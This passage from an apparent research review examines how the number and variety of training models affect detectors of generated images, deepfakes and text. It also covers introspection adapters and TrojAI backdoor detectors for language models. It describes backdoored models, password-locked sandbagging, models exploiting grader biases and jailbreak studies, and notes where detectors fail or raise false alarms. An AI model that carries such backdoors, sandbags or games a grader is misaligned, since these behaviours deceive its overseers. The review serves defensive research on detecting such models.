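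Some models have more than one parent, because developers merge models by averaging their weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that each fine-tuned model has exactly one parent and that no intermediate model is missing. A collection from a public hub will often break both assumptions.

Even a complete family tree is only a rough guide to how similar the models' outputs are. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 18 image generators with known ancestry, five of which were made by merging other models. Across the 153 pairs, distance on the tree had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the difference between the statistical traces the two generators leave in their images. The traces that a detector of generated images learns from one generator may therefore be more like those of a distant relative than those of a close one.

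### Choosing the next model

Suppose the laboratory can afford one more model. If ρ is 0.5, a family of ten counts as 1.82 models and a family of eleven as 1.83. A model from a new family adds a full 1, which is 66 times as much as an eleventh member of an old one. (This assumes that the laboratory gives each family the best weight when it averages the results.)

One important use of near-copies in training is to pair a clean model with a backdoored one that is otherwise identical. Any difference between the two must come from the backdoor, so the detector can't tell them apart by recognizing the model family. Two models per family may therefore be better than one, but a tenth will usually add little.

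Too many models of one kind may make a tool worse. Shenoy and colleagues had eight categories of training models and trained an adapter on each possible set of seven. The seven adapters whose training included a category of 100 models with harmless role-play behaviours described an average of 25.6% of the harmful behaviours in AuditBench, while the one trained without that category described 40.5%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapters not to report harmful behaviour. The 40.5% comes from a single adapter, though, and results vary between training runs. Shenoy and colleagues suggest trying many more categories with fewer models in each.

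A map of model behaviour could show which kinds of models are missing from a collection. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) maps 79 models from at least 20 providers. Helm, Liu and Yang gave every model the same prompts, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and placed models with similar answers close together. They used a model's neighbours on the map to predict how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) would work on it.

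In each of 200 trials, they randomly chose 50 models as the known ones and predicted the results for the other 29, using each new model's results on only a few of the full test's 2,622 prompts. Their best method combines the map's prediction with the share of those prompts that succeeded. With 50 prompts, it identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94, where random guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect method 1.0.

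Most of that accuracy came from testing the new model directly. With 50 prompts, adding the map reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by only 0.2 percentage points. With five prompts, it reduced the error by 4.9 points, which is useful because a direct estimate from so few prompts is noisy. If half of all attacks work on a model, such an estimate is off by about 19 points on average. The random splits also made the task easier, since many of the 29 models had close relatives among the other 50. Yax and colleagues' test was harder in this respect because it left out whole families.

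Helm and colleagues also used the map to choose models for developing a defence, a single example of a refused attack placed before the user's prompt. They tuned this example on 23 models and applied the results to others. The defence from the nearest model on the map reduced successful attacks by about two percentage points more than one from the same provider. Defences from the same provider did no better than those from a randomly chosen model, so a shared provider may be a poor way to define a family.

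Three well-chosen models were nearly as good as all 23 for tuning the defence, but this does not show that three training models are enough for safety tools in general. When Helm and colleagues divided the population into three clusters, one contained 67 models, and the clusters were not clearly separated. One refusal example was also the best choice for about 40% of the target models, so the defence hardly needed to vary from model to model.

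The laboratory could use a similar map to pick training models, by repeatedly adding the candidate farthest from those it already has. But the map should be based on the same data its detector uses, such as weight statistics. A map based on answers to ordinary prompts would put a backdoored model right next to its clean twin.

A test set chosen to be as varied as possible overrepresents unusual models, so the detector's failure rate on that set isn't an estimate of its failure rate on P. The laboratory should therefore choose its training models for variety but draw its test models at random, preferably with only one or two from each family.

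## Measured gains from adding training models

The theory gives only a wide range for the number of training models a tool needs, such as five to about 1,040 for a detector with a domain shattering dimension of 3. A developer can narrow the range by fitting the same tool on more and more models and testing every version on models excluded from all the training sets. This is easiest for detectors of generated images, because thousands of image generators are free to download and each can produce hundreds of training pictures.

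### From 3 image generators to 3,333

For Community Forensics, Park and Owens downloaded generators from Hugging Face in order of popularity and sampled about 400 pictures from each of 4,763. As far as they could tell, all of these are latent diffusion models, which start with random noise in a compressed version of the picture and remove the noise step by step. Many are variations on one model, Stable Diffusion.

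They then trained detectors on random sets of between 3 and 3,333 of these generators, with ten sets for each number. The training set always had 100,000 pictures, so with 3,333 generators each contributed at most about 30. Performance rose steadily with the number of generators and began to flatten beyond about 1,000. The number of pictures didn't change, so the gain must have come from the generators. (ARCGEN's comparison of architecture combinations couldn't separate the two.)

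The gain was largest on generators unlike any in the training set. These included GANs (generative adversarial networks), an older type that produces a picture in one pass, and diffusion models that work directly on pixels. Park and Owens suggest that even closely related generators add variety to the training set through their subject matter, image processing or architecture. A detector trained on three generators can mistake a quirk of their image processing for a sign of AI, but this is less likely with a thousand generators because they have few quirks in common.

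A second experiment compared detectors trained on 1,000 randomly chosen generators with detectors trained on the ten most downloaded. Those trained on the thousand did better at every data size, and adding pictures beyond about 27,000 brought little improvement. The two sets of generators differ in popularity as well as number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of number. The gap was wider in accuracy than in average precision, which, like AUC, depends only on how the scores rank the pictures. A detector trained on ten generators may therefore rank pictures fairly well but have a badly placed threshold, so a developer who looks only at AUC may underestimate how many generators are needed.

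Park and Owens also picked 19 generators by hand, including GANs, pixel-based diffusion models and an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece. On 11 commercial generators, a detector trained on these 19 did about as well as one trained on all 4,763, though it used less than half as many training pictures. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone.

However, a detector trained on a more varied collection can still do worse. RED140, an earlier collection, has 140,000 pictures from 140 generators of many types. A detector trained on it got 56.2% right on Park and Owens's main test set, while one trained on GenImage's eight generators got 81.8%. The main reason is probably that most of GenImage's generators are diffusion models, as are most of those in the test set. But the GenImage detector also had ten times as many training pictures and a different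 design, so the choice of generators may not explain the whole gap.

The best Community Forensics detector got 89.2% right on the same test set. Park and Owens consider such error rates too high for many critical uses.

### When more generators make a detector worse

*Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the finished Community Forensics detector (Park and Owens, 2024) on six benchmarks. That detector, trained on 4,700 generators, averaged 86.9%, while two detectors trained on eight and nine generators averaged 75.4% and 83.2%. But B-Free averaged 85.0% with fake pictures from only one generator. Its makers used that generator to repaint real photographs, so that the real and fake pictures would have similar content. This method is much like pairing a clean model with its backdoored twin, and it made up for nearly all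 the difference between training on one generator and training on 4,700.

Qin and colleagues argue that adding generators helps at first and then does harm. They trained detectors on about 8,000 generated pictures from one, two, four or eight generators, and on about 9,000 from thousands of generators. Accuracy fell as the number of generators rose. This doesn't contradict Park and Owens, because Qin and colleagues tested each detector on new pictures from its own mixture of generators, so the tests also became harder as generators were added.

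The better evidence comes from retraining existing detectors on the thousands of generators. UniFD puts a simple classifier on top of a frozen image encoder, a network already trained to summarize pictures. It averages 77% on four of the benchmarks when trained on one GAN, and 60% after retraining on thousands of generators.

The frozen encoder seems to be the cause. Qin and colleagues' plain classifier on a frozen encoder also averaged 60%, but accuracy rose to 89% on the same training data when they let a LoRA adapter adjust the encoder. Their complete detector, which also describes each picture as a mixture of 64 typical patterns, reached 96% on these four benchmarks and 90.4% on all six. Park and Owens had also found that freezing the encoder consistently lowered performance. A laboratory whose detector gets worse as it adds models should therefore check whether the detector is flexible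 enough before blaming the models.

Adding more generators of one type can also make a detector worse on other types. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) trained a standard detector on two, three and four generators. With more GANs, it got better at recognizing GAN pictures and much worse at recognizing those from diffusion models. In *D³* (2024), by contrast, a detector designed for mixed training sets improved steadily on 12 unseen generators as its training set grew from one generator to eight. Those results are averages over three random orders of adding generators.

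A developer can also get more variety out of a single generator. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, note that detectors with large training sets still do worse when a generator's settings change. They make small changes to a generator's internal representations, search for the resulting pictures that are hardest for the detector to classify, and train it on those. This improved detection of unseen generators on several benchmarks without adding any generators to the training set.

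### Power laws for faked faces and voices

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection*, built a collection of faces called ScaleDF, with 8.8 million fake pictures from 102 methods. Some methods swap one person's face for another's, some make a face move in time with speech, and some create a face from nothing. The researchers trained detectors on random sets of 11 to 64 methods out of 88, with ten sets of each size. They tested them on seven datasets, one of which contained only new methods, such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. The average error followed a power law in the number of methods, N:

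1 − AUC = 0.618 × N^(−0.375).

The formula gives an AUC of about 0.75 with 11 methods and 0.87 with 64. Each doubling removes 23% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes more than six times as many methods. Going from 60 methods to 120 would raise the AUC from 0.87 to 0.90, and reaching 0.95 would take about 800. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off, but the data behind the formula stop at 64 methods, so the 800 figure is a long extrapolation.

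Each added method brought its own pictures, so some of the gain may come from having more pictures. The ten sets of each size also overlap, so their results vary less than those of ten unrelated sets would. For example, any two sets of 64 methods out of 88 share at least 40.

Wang and colleagues found a similar law for the number of datasets that supplied the real photographs, with a steeper exponent of 0.476. For a backdoor detector, the equivalent of a real photograph is a clean model. This result suggests that developers, who usually focus on varying the backdoors, should vary the clean models as well.

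*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), however, added about 14 million ScaleDF samples to an existing 2.3 million training faces, and AUC for face fakes fell by 4.9% in relative terms. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) trained a detector on 25,000 of ScaleDF's real photographs and one fake made from each with a generic blending procedure. The detector reached a mean AUC of 0.913 without training on ScaleDF's fakes or the output of any other deepfake method.

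The likely explanation is that many deepfakes paste a new face onto an existing picture, and the blending leaves traces. A developer who knows what the traces look like can imitate them without any training models. A detector of this kind would presumably do worse on methods that don't blend anything.

In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), detectors trained on FaceForensics++, an older dataset with four deepfake methods, got only about 80% right on a new collection that includes popular deepfakes from social media. Detectors trained on the new collection did about 10% better across datasets.

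*A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Huang, Mao and Qian, 2025) trained detectors on up to 16 voice generators, with three random draws for each number of generators, and tested them on ten datasets from outside the training data. It also found a power law. The best detector overall was trained on 2,500 recordings from each of the 16 generators, or 40,000 fake recordings in total, the same number that was available from each single generator.

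Adding generators clearly improved the detector's accuracy at a fixed threshold, but had a less consistent effect on how well it separated real from fake speech at the best possible threshold. Park and Owens saw the same pattern with pictures. Adding sources of real speech improved the separation but sometimes lowered the accuracy. A tool may therefore need many generators to set its threshold and many sources of real material to separate real from fake well.

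Huang and colleagues then pooled existing speech datasets and took at most 500 fake recordings from each combination of source and generator. This cut the training data from 6,400 hours to about 200, and the average error fell from 3.29% to 2.77%.

### One language model can be enough, or not

Studies of machine-written text have mostly compared a few training sets instead of adding models one by one. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained five detectors on text from ChatGPT alone and tested them on text from five other language models. One training model was enough for detection to carry over to new models, but not to a new kind of text. On questions from the same collection used in training, one detector had AUCs of 0.976 to 0.993 across all five models. On a different collection of questions, another detector had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.61, whichever model had written the answers.

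*LLMTrace* (2025) removed model families from a large training set, one at a time. The detection score for the missing family fell by less than 1.5%. However, one of the three held-out targets was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's answers, so it was also related to a second family that the experiment had not deliberately removed.

Results on newer language models are less encouraging. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) compared classifiers trained on two different collections, neither of which included text from GPT-5.2. One missed 3.4% of GPT-5.2's texts and the other missed 23.3%. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) describes a detector that measures how much the transitions between sentences vary. It had trouble with GPT-5, whose transitions are unusually uniform, and adding GPT-5 to the training set helped only partly. If the feature a tool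 measures works poorly for some models, adding those models to the training set may not be enough.

### Thousands of fine-tunes with one kind of secret

For tools that examine language models, the most detailed curve comes from Diff Interpretation Tuning, the forerunner of introspection adapters. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B. Each copy learned to bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when a prompt began with a certain code. They trained one adapter on up to 4,660 copies to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical).

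| Training models | Average score | Answers with a score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 | 1% |
| 18 | 1.60 | 7% |
| 36 | 2.32 | 22% |
| 72 | 3.24 | 44% |
| 145 | 3.78 | 58% |
| 291 | 4.17 | 69% |
| 582 | 4.49 | 78% |
| 1,165 | 4.73 | 89% |
| 2,330 | 4.55 | 80% |
| 4,660 | 4.78 | 88% |

Asking the copies directly, with no adapter, scored 1.21, so training on four models gave no improvement. With 60 training models, the adapter would be on the steepest part of the curve, where doubling the number makes a large difference. Adding more after about 1,000 makes little difference. With 100 test models, each average has a standard error of about 0.1, so the dip at 2,330 training models may well be due to chance.

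This curve was affordable because the copies were small. Fine-tuning each one took about 29 seconds on a single H100 graphics card and cost 1.6 cents in rental. Fine-tuning all 4,660 training models would take about 38 hours and cost $75, not including the text to train them on. How hard it is to get enough training models therefore depends heavily on the kind of tool.

The adapter also worked when a different trigger hid the topic, scoring 4.66 with an invisible character at the start of the prompt. But when Goel, Kim and colleagues trained another version to name the trigger code, it got none of the 100 right.

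Goel, Kim and colleagues then tested the topic adapter on copies that had learned a news story instead of a favourite topic, and it scored 1.25. An adapter trained on 8,760 news copies scored 4.22 on other news copies but only 1.22 on the topic copies. For generalizing to a new kind of behaviour, thousands of models that had all learned the same kind effectively counted as one example. Goel, Kim and colleagues blamed the lack of diversity in their training data, and Shenoy and colleagues took up the problem six months later.

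### How an introspection adapter is trained

Shenoy and colleagues used 682 fine-tuned copies in eight categories:

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
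| Heuristic following | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with unrelated quirks as a distraction |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |

For most categories, they first instructed the base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to show the desired behaviour. A second language model discarded answers that didn't show it. They then fine-tuned a copy of the base model on the remaining answers, so that it behaved this way without being instructed to. They also wrote a first-person description of each behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

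At each step of the adapter's training, the program picks several copies and several questions about unusual behaviour. It attaches the same introspection adapter to every copy and adjusts the adapter to make each copy more likely to describe its own behaviour correctly. The weights that produce the behaviours stay frozen. The adapter can't succeed by memorizing one description because the correct answer differs between copies.

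The second stage is meant to reduce invented answers. Shenoy and colleagues reserve a tenth of the behaviours for this stage and have the adapter describe them. A language model scores the descriptions from 1 to 10. The researchers pair descriptions that scored at least 7 with ones that scored at least two points lower, and also pair true descriptions with descriptions of other behaviours. They then use direct preference optimization to train the adapter to prefer the better description in each pair. This raised the share of correct descriptions on behaviours like those in training and on AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours.

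### From one category to seven

To measure the effect of variety, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one, three, five and seven categories. They used seven different combinations for each number except the last. On new behaviours from the training categories, the share of correct answers rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

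The first of these increases may have little to do with generalization. If the test behaviours always came from all seven categories, an adapter trained on one category had seen only a seventh of them. Suppose every adapter describes 64.4% of behaviours from categories it has seen and 13.2% of the rest. An adapter trained on one category would then score about 20.5% overall, which matches the measured score, even if adding categories never improved performance on unseen ones. The AuditBench curve is better evidence of generalization because none of the adapters had trained on the AuditBench models.

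Each new category also adds models, so these curves don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. In another experiment, this time with Llama 3.3 70B, Shenoy and colleagues reduced only the quantity, keeping all eight categories but using 40% of the behaviours in each. The adapter did nearly as well on the training categories and just as well on AuditBench, so about 270 models were as useful as 682 for unfamiliar behaviours. The mix of categories also has to be balanced, because adding the harmless role-play models seems to have made adapters worse at reporting harmful behaviour.

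The size of the base model also had a large effect. With the same five categories, adapters described 37.7% of new behaviours on the smallest Qwen3 model tested (0.6 billion weights) and 77.3% on the 14-billion-weight model. Without an adapter, models of every size described fewer than 10%. Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important reason their adapters generalize better than those of Goel, Kim and colleagues, ahead of the variety of training models and the second training stage.

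Some other tests were very different from the training data. One involved nine models that answer harmful requests if both the request and the answer are in code. The adapter's reports led to the right conclusion about seven of them at least once in five attempts. On a model trained to exploit 52 biases in an automatic grader, the adapter reported 16, compared with two when the researchers asked the model directly. The adapter never mentioned that the model was trying to please the grader.

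### A small adapter with many false alarms

The full adapter for Qwen3-14B changes every layer, but a much smaller one achieved 68.9% of its performance by making a rank-1 LoRA change, the simplest possible kind, to a single layer. Even adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already contain the information and need only a small change to output it.

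This helps explain why a few hundred training models are enough, but it doesn't provide a useful guarantee. If the fixed list has 5,000 numbers of four bits each, the list formula requires about 139,000 training models for a failure rate of 10%, even if the tool makes no mistakes on any of them. The experiment shows that a tool can work with far fewer.

False alarms remain the main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues tested an adapter on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. The adapter reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these models, but also in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The researchers had no harmless models for comparison, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary fine-tunes is unknown.

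Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested introspection adapters on seven other implanted behaviours. The adapters detected some but missed others entirely, consistently reporting wrong behaviours instead. The paper's alternative detected all seven and made about half as many false reports. However, it trains a new adapter for each target and needs the target's fine-tuning data, which an outside laboratory often won't have. All seven behaviours were again implanted, whereas *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends introspection training to unplanned changes.

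### Why curves level off

A curve sometimes levels off because the developer has enough training models, but it can also level off because another part of the system limits the tool. The adapter for secret topics scored 4.78 out of 5, so it had little room to improve. The adapter that scored 10% on AuditBench had plenty of room, and the limit there seems to come from the base model. Adapters for Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, did far better on AuditBench with the same number of categories. For UniFD, the limit was the frozen encoder.

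The Community Forensics curve probably flattened instead because new generators increasingly resembled ones already in the training set. The detector could still improve, as it did when Park and Owens added the 19 hand-picked generators. A developer who sees a plateau can test for this by adding a few models of a different kind. If performance rises, the collection lacked variety; otherwise, the tool or the base model may be the problem.

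A larger random sample also tends to be more varied, so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate. Suppose 1% of the models in P are of some unusual kind. A random sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If the kind makes up only 0.1% of P, it takes about 3,000 models to reach 95%. Part of the apparent benefit of sampling thousands of models may therefore come from including a rare kind, and a developer who knew about that kind could have gotten that part by deliberately adding one such model. Even a very large sample from P won't include kinds of model that P doesn't produce.

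The measured gains also come more slowly than the theory might suggest. The bound on the failure rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the number of training models nearly halves the bound, whereas doubling the number of deepfake methods removed only 23% of the error. However, the bound is for the share of models on which a tool exceeds its tolerance, while the curve is for average AUC. The theorem also assumes that some candidate tool does well on essentially every model and that the test models come from P, but most of the deepfake test sets came from other research groups, with different faces, methods and image processing.

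Nearly all of these curves plot averages, so a developer who wants a failure rate has to check the results for each test model and count the failures.

The hypothetical laboratory could run a small experiment of this kind on its own 60 training models. It would set aside one of the six families for testing, then fit one detector on ten models from a single remaining family and another on two models from each of the five remaining families. Both detectors would have ten training models, so any consistent difference between them must come from variety. Repeating this with each family set aside in turn would give six comparisons. If the detector trained on five families did better in all six, that would be fairly good evidence for collecting new families. If the two kinds of detector were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this result would be about 1.6%. The comparisons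 aren't quite independent, though, because they reuse the same families.

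## Models built in new ways

All the guarantees so far assume that the target model comes from P, the distribution that produced the training and test models. The laboratory's next model may come from a different distribution, Q, because developers have adopted a new architecture or training method. If Q is close to P, part of the guarantee still holds, and there are two standard ways to calculate how much.

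### Two bounds for a changed distribution

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of models. The models on which a detector fails are one such set, so

failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + total variation distance.

A detector that passes all 60 independent tests has a failure rate of at most 4.9% under P, at 95% confidence. If the distance between P and Q is 0.2, its failure rate under Q is at most 24.9%, at the same confidence.

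The other bound uses a ratio. If Q never makes a model more than B times as likely as P does, it can't make the whole set of failures more than B times as likely either, so

failure rate under Q ≤ B × failure rate under P.

If the failure rate under P is 1% and B = 10, the failure rate under Q is at most 10%. Showing that the rate under P is at most 1% takes 299 test models from P without a failure, whereas showing directly that the rate under Q is at most 10% would take only 29 models from Q without a failure.

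Which bound is tighter depends on how the models change. Suppose Qwen fine-tunes make up 10% of the models from P and 30% of those from Q, and nothing else about the mix changes. The distance is then 0.2 and B is 3. For the detector with a 4.9% failure rate, the ratio bound gives 14.7% and the distance bound gives 24.9%. The ratio bound can't be improved here, because all the failures might be on Qwen fine-tunes. The detector would then fail on 49% of Qwen fine-tunes, and so on 14.7% of the models from Q.

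Now suppose 80% of the models from Q are like those from P, and the other 20% have an architecture that P never produces. The distance is again 0.2, but no finite B is large enough, so only the distance bound applies. Because the detector could fail on every model with the new architecture, more tests on models from P can't bring that bound below 20%. If all the models from Q have the new architecture, the distance is 1 and the bound is above 100%. Neither bound therefore gives any information about how well the detector works on the new architecture.

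### Estimating the distance

To use either bound, the laboratory needs a value for the distance or for B. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that finite samples don't allow an accurate estimate of the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions. They replace it with a narrower measure, which considers only the sets of examples on which two candidate classifiers can disagree. A developer can estimate this kind of distance without labels by training a classifier to tell old examples from new ones. The better the classifier does, the further apart the distributions are.

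Their bound on the error under Q is the sum of four terms:

- the error under P
- half the new distance, as estimated from unlabelled examples
- an allowance for the error in that estimate
- λ, the lowest total error on P and Q together that any single candidate can achieve.

The allowance alone makes the bound useless for a laboratory with 60 models. Even for candidates with a VC dimension of 1, it adds 188 percentage points when there are 60 unlabelled models from each distribution. Reducing it to ten points would take about 42,000 models from each distribution. A probe's examples are answers, which are much easier to collect than models, but a linear probe that reads 4,096 activations would need about 260 million answers from each distribution to reach ten points.

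The last term, λ, is a deeper problem because nobody can estimate it without labels from Q. For a backdoor detector, λ depends on whether any candidate can recognize backdoors in both the old architectures and the new one, which is what the laboratory wanted to find out.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the assumptions

A cleverer algorithm wouldn't remove the need for such assumptions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study learners that have labelled examples from the old distribution and only unlabelled ones from the new. They consider three assumptions:

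- The unlabelled examples from the two distributions are similar.
- Some candidate classifier has a low error on both.
- The same input has the same chance of each label in both.

They prove that if either of the first two is missing, the remaining assumptions can't guarantee success for any algorithm.

A simple case shows why similarity matters. Suppose a detector reads one number from each model, and that number is always below 1 for the old architectures and between 5 and 6 for a new one. The new architecture's backdoored models might be those above 5.5 or those below it. The labelled old models and the unlabelled new ones look the same in both cases. Any detector that is right about a new model in one case is wrong about it in the other, so it misclassifies at least half of the new models in one case or the other.

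Developers sometimes try to correct for a changed distribution by giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues show that this is unreliable. They describe pairs of problems that look identical in the training data, but reweighting helps a lot with one and does serious damage with the other.

Stronger assumptions help only partly. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assume that the two distributions are very closely related and that a small set of candidates includes a perfect one, yet the total number of examples required still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the new distribution. That would suit the laboratory, which can download models with a new architecture long before anyone knows which of them have backdoors.

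### TrojAI's hidden models

Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much worse a detector does on new kinds of models, and the TrojAI programme provides the most evidence. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the programme, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in TrojAI's datasets, about half of them with backdoors. The models range from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion weights, and their tasks include recognizing images, answering questions and detecting malware.

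Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran on a machine with no internet access. Teams could not inspect the test models or adjust the detector while it ran. But they could submit a new version about every 12 hours and might have learned something about the test models from their scores, so the organizers kept another set of models in reserve. In the fourth round, the entries they examined did no better on the test models than on the reserve set, so this kind of overfitting doesn't seem to have happened.

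In that same round, the settings that Reese and colleagues analysed allowed the random model generator to produce about 900 million different models, and they had results for only about 300. But the number of possible models doesn't matter when estimating a failure rate under P. A detector that got 288 randomly drawn models right would have a failure rate of at most about 1%, whether the generator could produce a thousand models or 900 million.

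The 900 million matters when the target comes from a small part of P. Suppose every combination of settings is equally likely under P, and one developer uses a thousandth of them. B is then 1,000, so a detector with a failure rate of 0.1% under P could fail on all of that developer's models.

A sample of 300 is also too small to show reliably which settings make backdoors hard to detect. In the February 2021 round, detectors had more trouble with models that were less accurate at their own task, but in September 2022 they had more trouble with the more accurate ones. Both the detectors and the model generator had changed in between, so the reason for the reversal isn't clear.

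### A different starting point for training

A detector can fail on models with a familiar architecture if their training started from different weights. One TrojAI detector compares the weights of different models position by position. This works well for fine-tunes of the same original, which mostly keep its units in the same order, but not for models trained from different random weights. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes the effect of order but also discards each weight's position.

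Reese and colleagues report the AUC of both versions, each fitted to the collection in question:

| Models | Training started from | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Small photographs in 10 classes, ResNet18 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes, ResNet18 | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
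| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Pre-trained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Pre-trained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | Pre-trained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helps with three of the four collections that started from random weights and hurts with all three that started from pre-trained models. A developer who had tested only on fine-tunes would have chosen the unsorted version, which performs close to chance on two of the collections that started from random weights.

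A few training models can be enough with the right version. On 400 small classifiers of clothing pictures, all trained from random weights, the sorted version reached an AUC above 0.95 with 20 training models. It reached up to 0.99 even when the training and test models had different triggers.

### Weaker backdoors

A model can also fall outside P because of its backdoor. In a 2024 round for language models, the organizers accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Their training process also produced models with less reliable backdoors, which they excluded, so such models had zero probability under P.

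Reese and colleagues later tried the top detectors on some of the rejected models. Four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the official test. On the weaker backdoors their results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. The official test had only 12 models, so even classifying all 12 correctly would rule out only failure rates above 22%.

In a 2023 round for question-answering models, weaker backdoors made much less difference. The median detector lost less than 0.05 in AUC, although most of the backdoors were far below the strength required in the official test. That round had 120 training models and the 2024 round had 12, which may be part of the explanation. But the 2024 models were also much larger, so comparing the two rounds doesn't isolate the effect of the number of training models.

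### New tasks and larger models

Reese and colleagues found that a detection technique that worked on image models often failed on language models, and that teams had to do a lot of work to adapt to each new area.

A method could fail even on a second round of the same task. The unsorted weight detector had an AUC of 0.96 on object-detection models from August 2022. It scored only 0.52 on those from February 2023, although it had 121 models from that round to learn from. Another detector reached 0.93 on the same models, so the backdoors were still detectable.

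Methods that look for statistical traces in the weights also got worse as models grew, because a backdoor leaves a fainter trace among billions of weights. A larger model gives the detector more numbers to choose from, so it may need more training models to find the useful ones, but large models are also the hardest to produce in quantity. TrojAI's first four image rounds each released at least 1,000 training models, while two language-model rounds in 2024 released 12 and 11. (The organizers also made training sets smaller on purpose, to encourage detectors that need little data.)

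Trigger inversion, which searches each target model for an input that sets off a backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. It should depend less on the choice of training models because most of the evidence comes from the target itself, but it takes far more computation.

Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, presumably because different methods fail on different models. But the gains from combining detectors didn't always carry over to the reserve models. TrojAI also didn't test reasoning models, AI agents or the largest language models, so its results provide little evidence about the systems most unlike those it tested.

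### Behaviours that nobody planned

Introspection adapters mostly learn from implanted behaviours, but fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour by accident. A company might fine-tune a model on customer-service conversations and find that it now refuses fewer dangerous requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to report such accidental changes.

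One test used 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face, which their owners had made for many different purposes. Each fine-tune received 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and a language model scored how far it complied. Comparing these scores with the base model's showed whether the fine-tune had become safer, riskier or neither in each category. The adapter had to make the fine-tune correctly report which of the three applied.

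Yoshida and colleagues trained on nine of the categories and about 80% of the models, and made sure that no owner's models appeared in both the training and test sets. They compared a standard adapter with their own design, DAIA, which processes the base model's activations separately from the changes that fine-tuning made to them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, along with the scores of an ordinary probe and of always giving the commonest answer in the training set:

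| Test | Base model | Commonest answer | Probe | Standard adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| New models, familiar categories | Gemma | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 43.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Familiar models, new categories | Gemma | 45.0 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
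| New models, new categories | Gemma | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

On familiar models, the standard adapter beat the most common answer by 16 to 18 percentage points, even though the categories were new. One likely reason is that a fine-tune that became riskier in nine categories probably became riskier in the other four too, so an adapter could do well just by recognizing the model. It can't do that with new models. The standard adapter's advantage shrank to seven points for Qwen and disappeared for Gemma. When the categories were also new, the adapter did worse than the most common answer for both models.

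DAIA did better on new models, but its 51.9% for Gemma in the hardest test overstates how well it did. Its macro-F1, which gives the three possible answers equal weight, was 26.3, below the 31.3 for random guessing. This suggests that it usually gave the most common answer.

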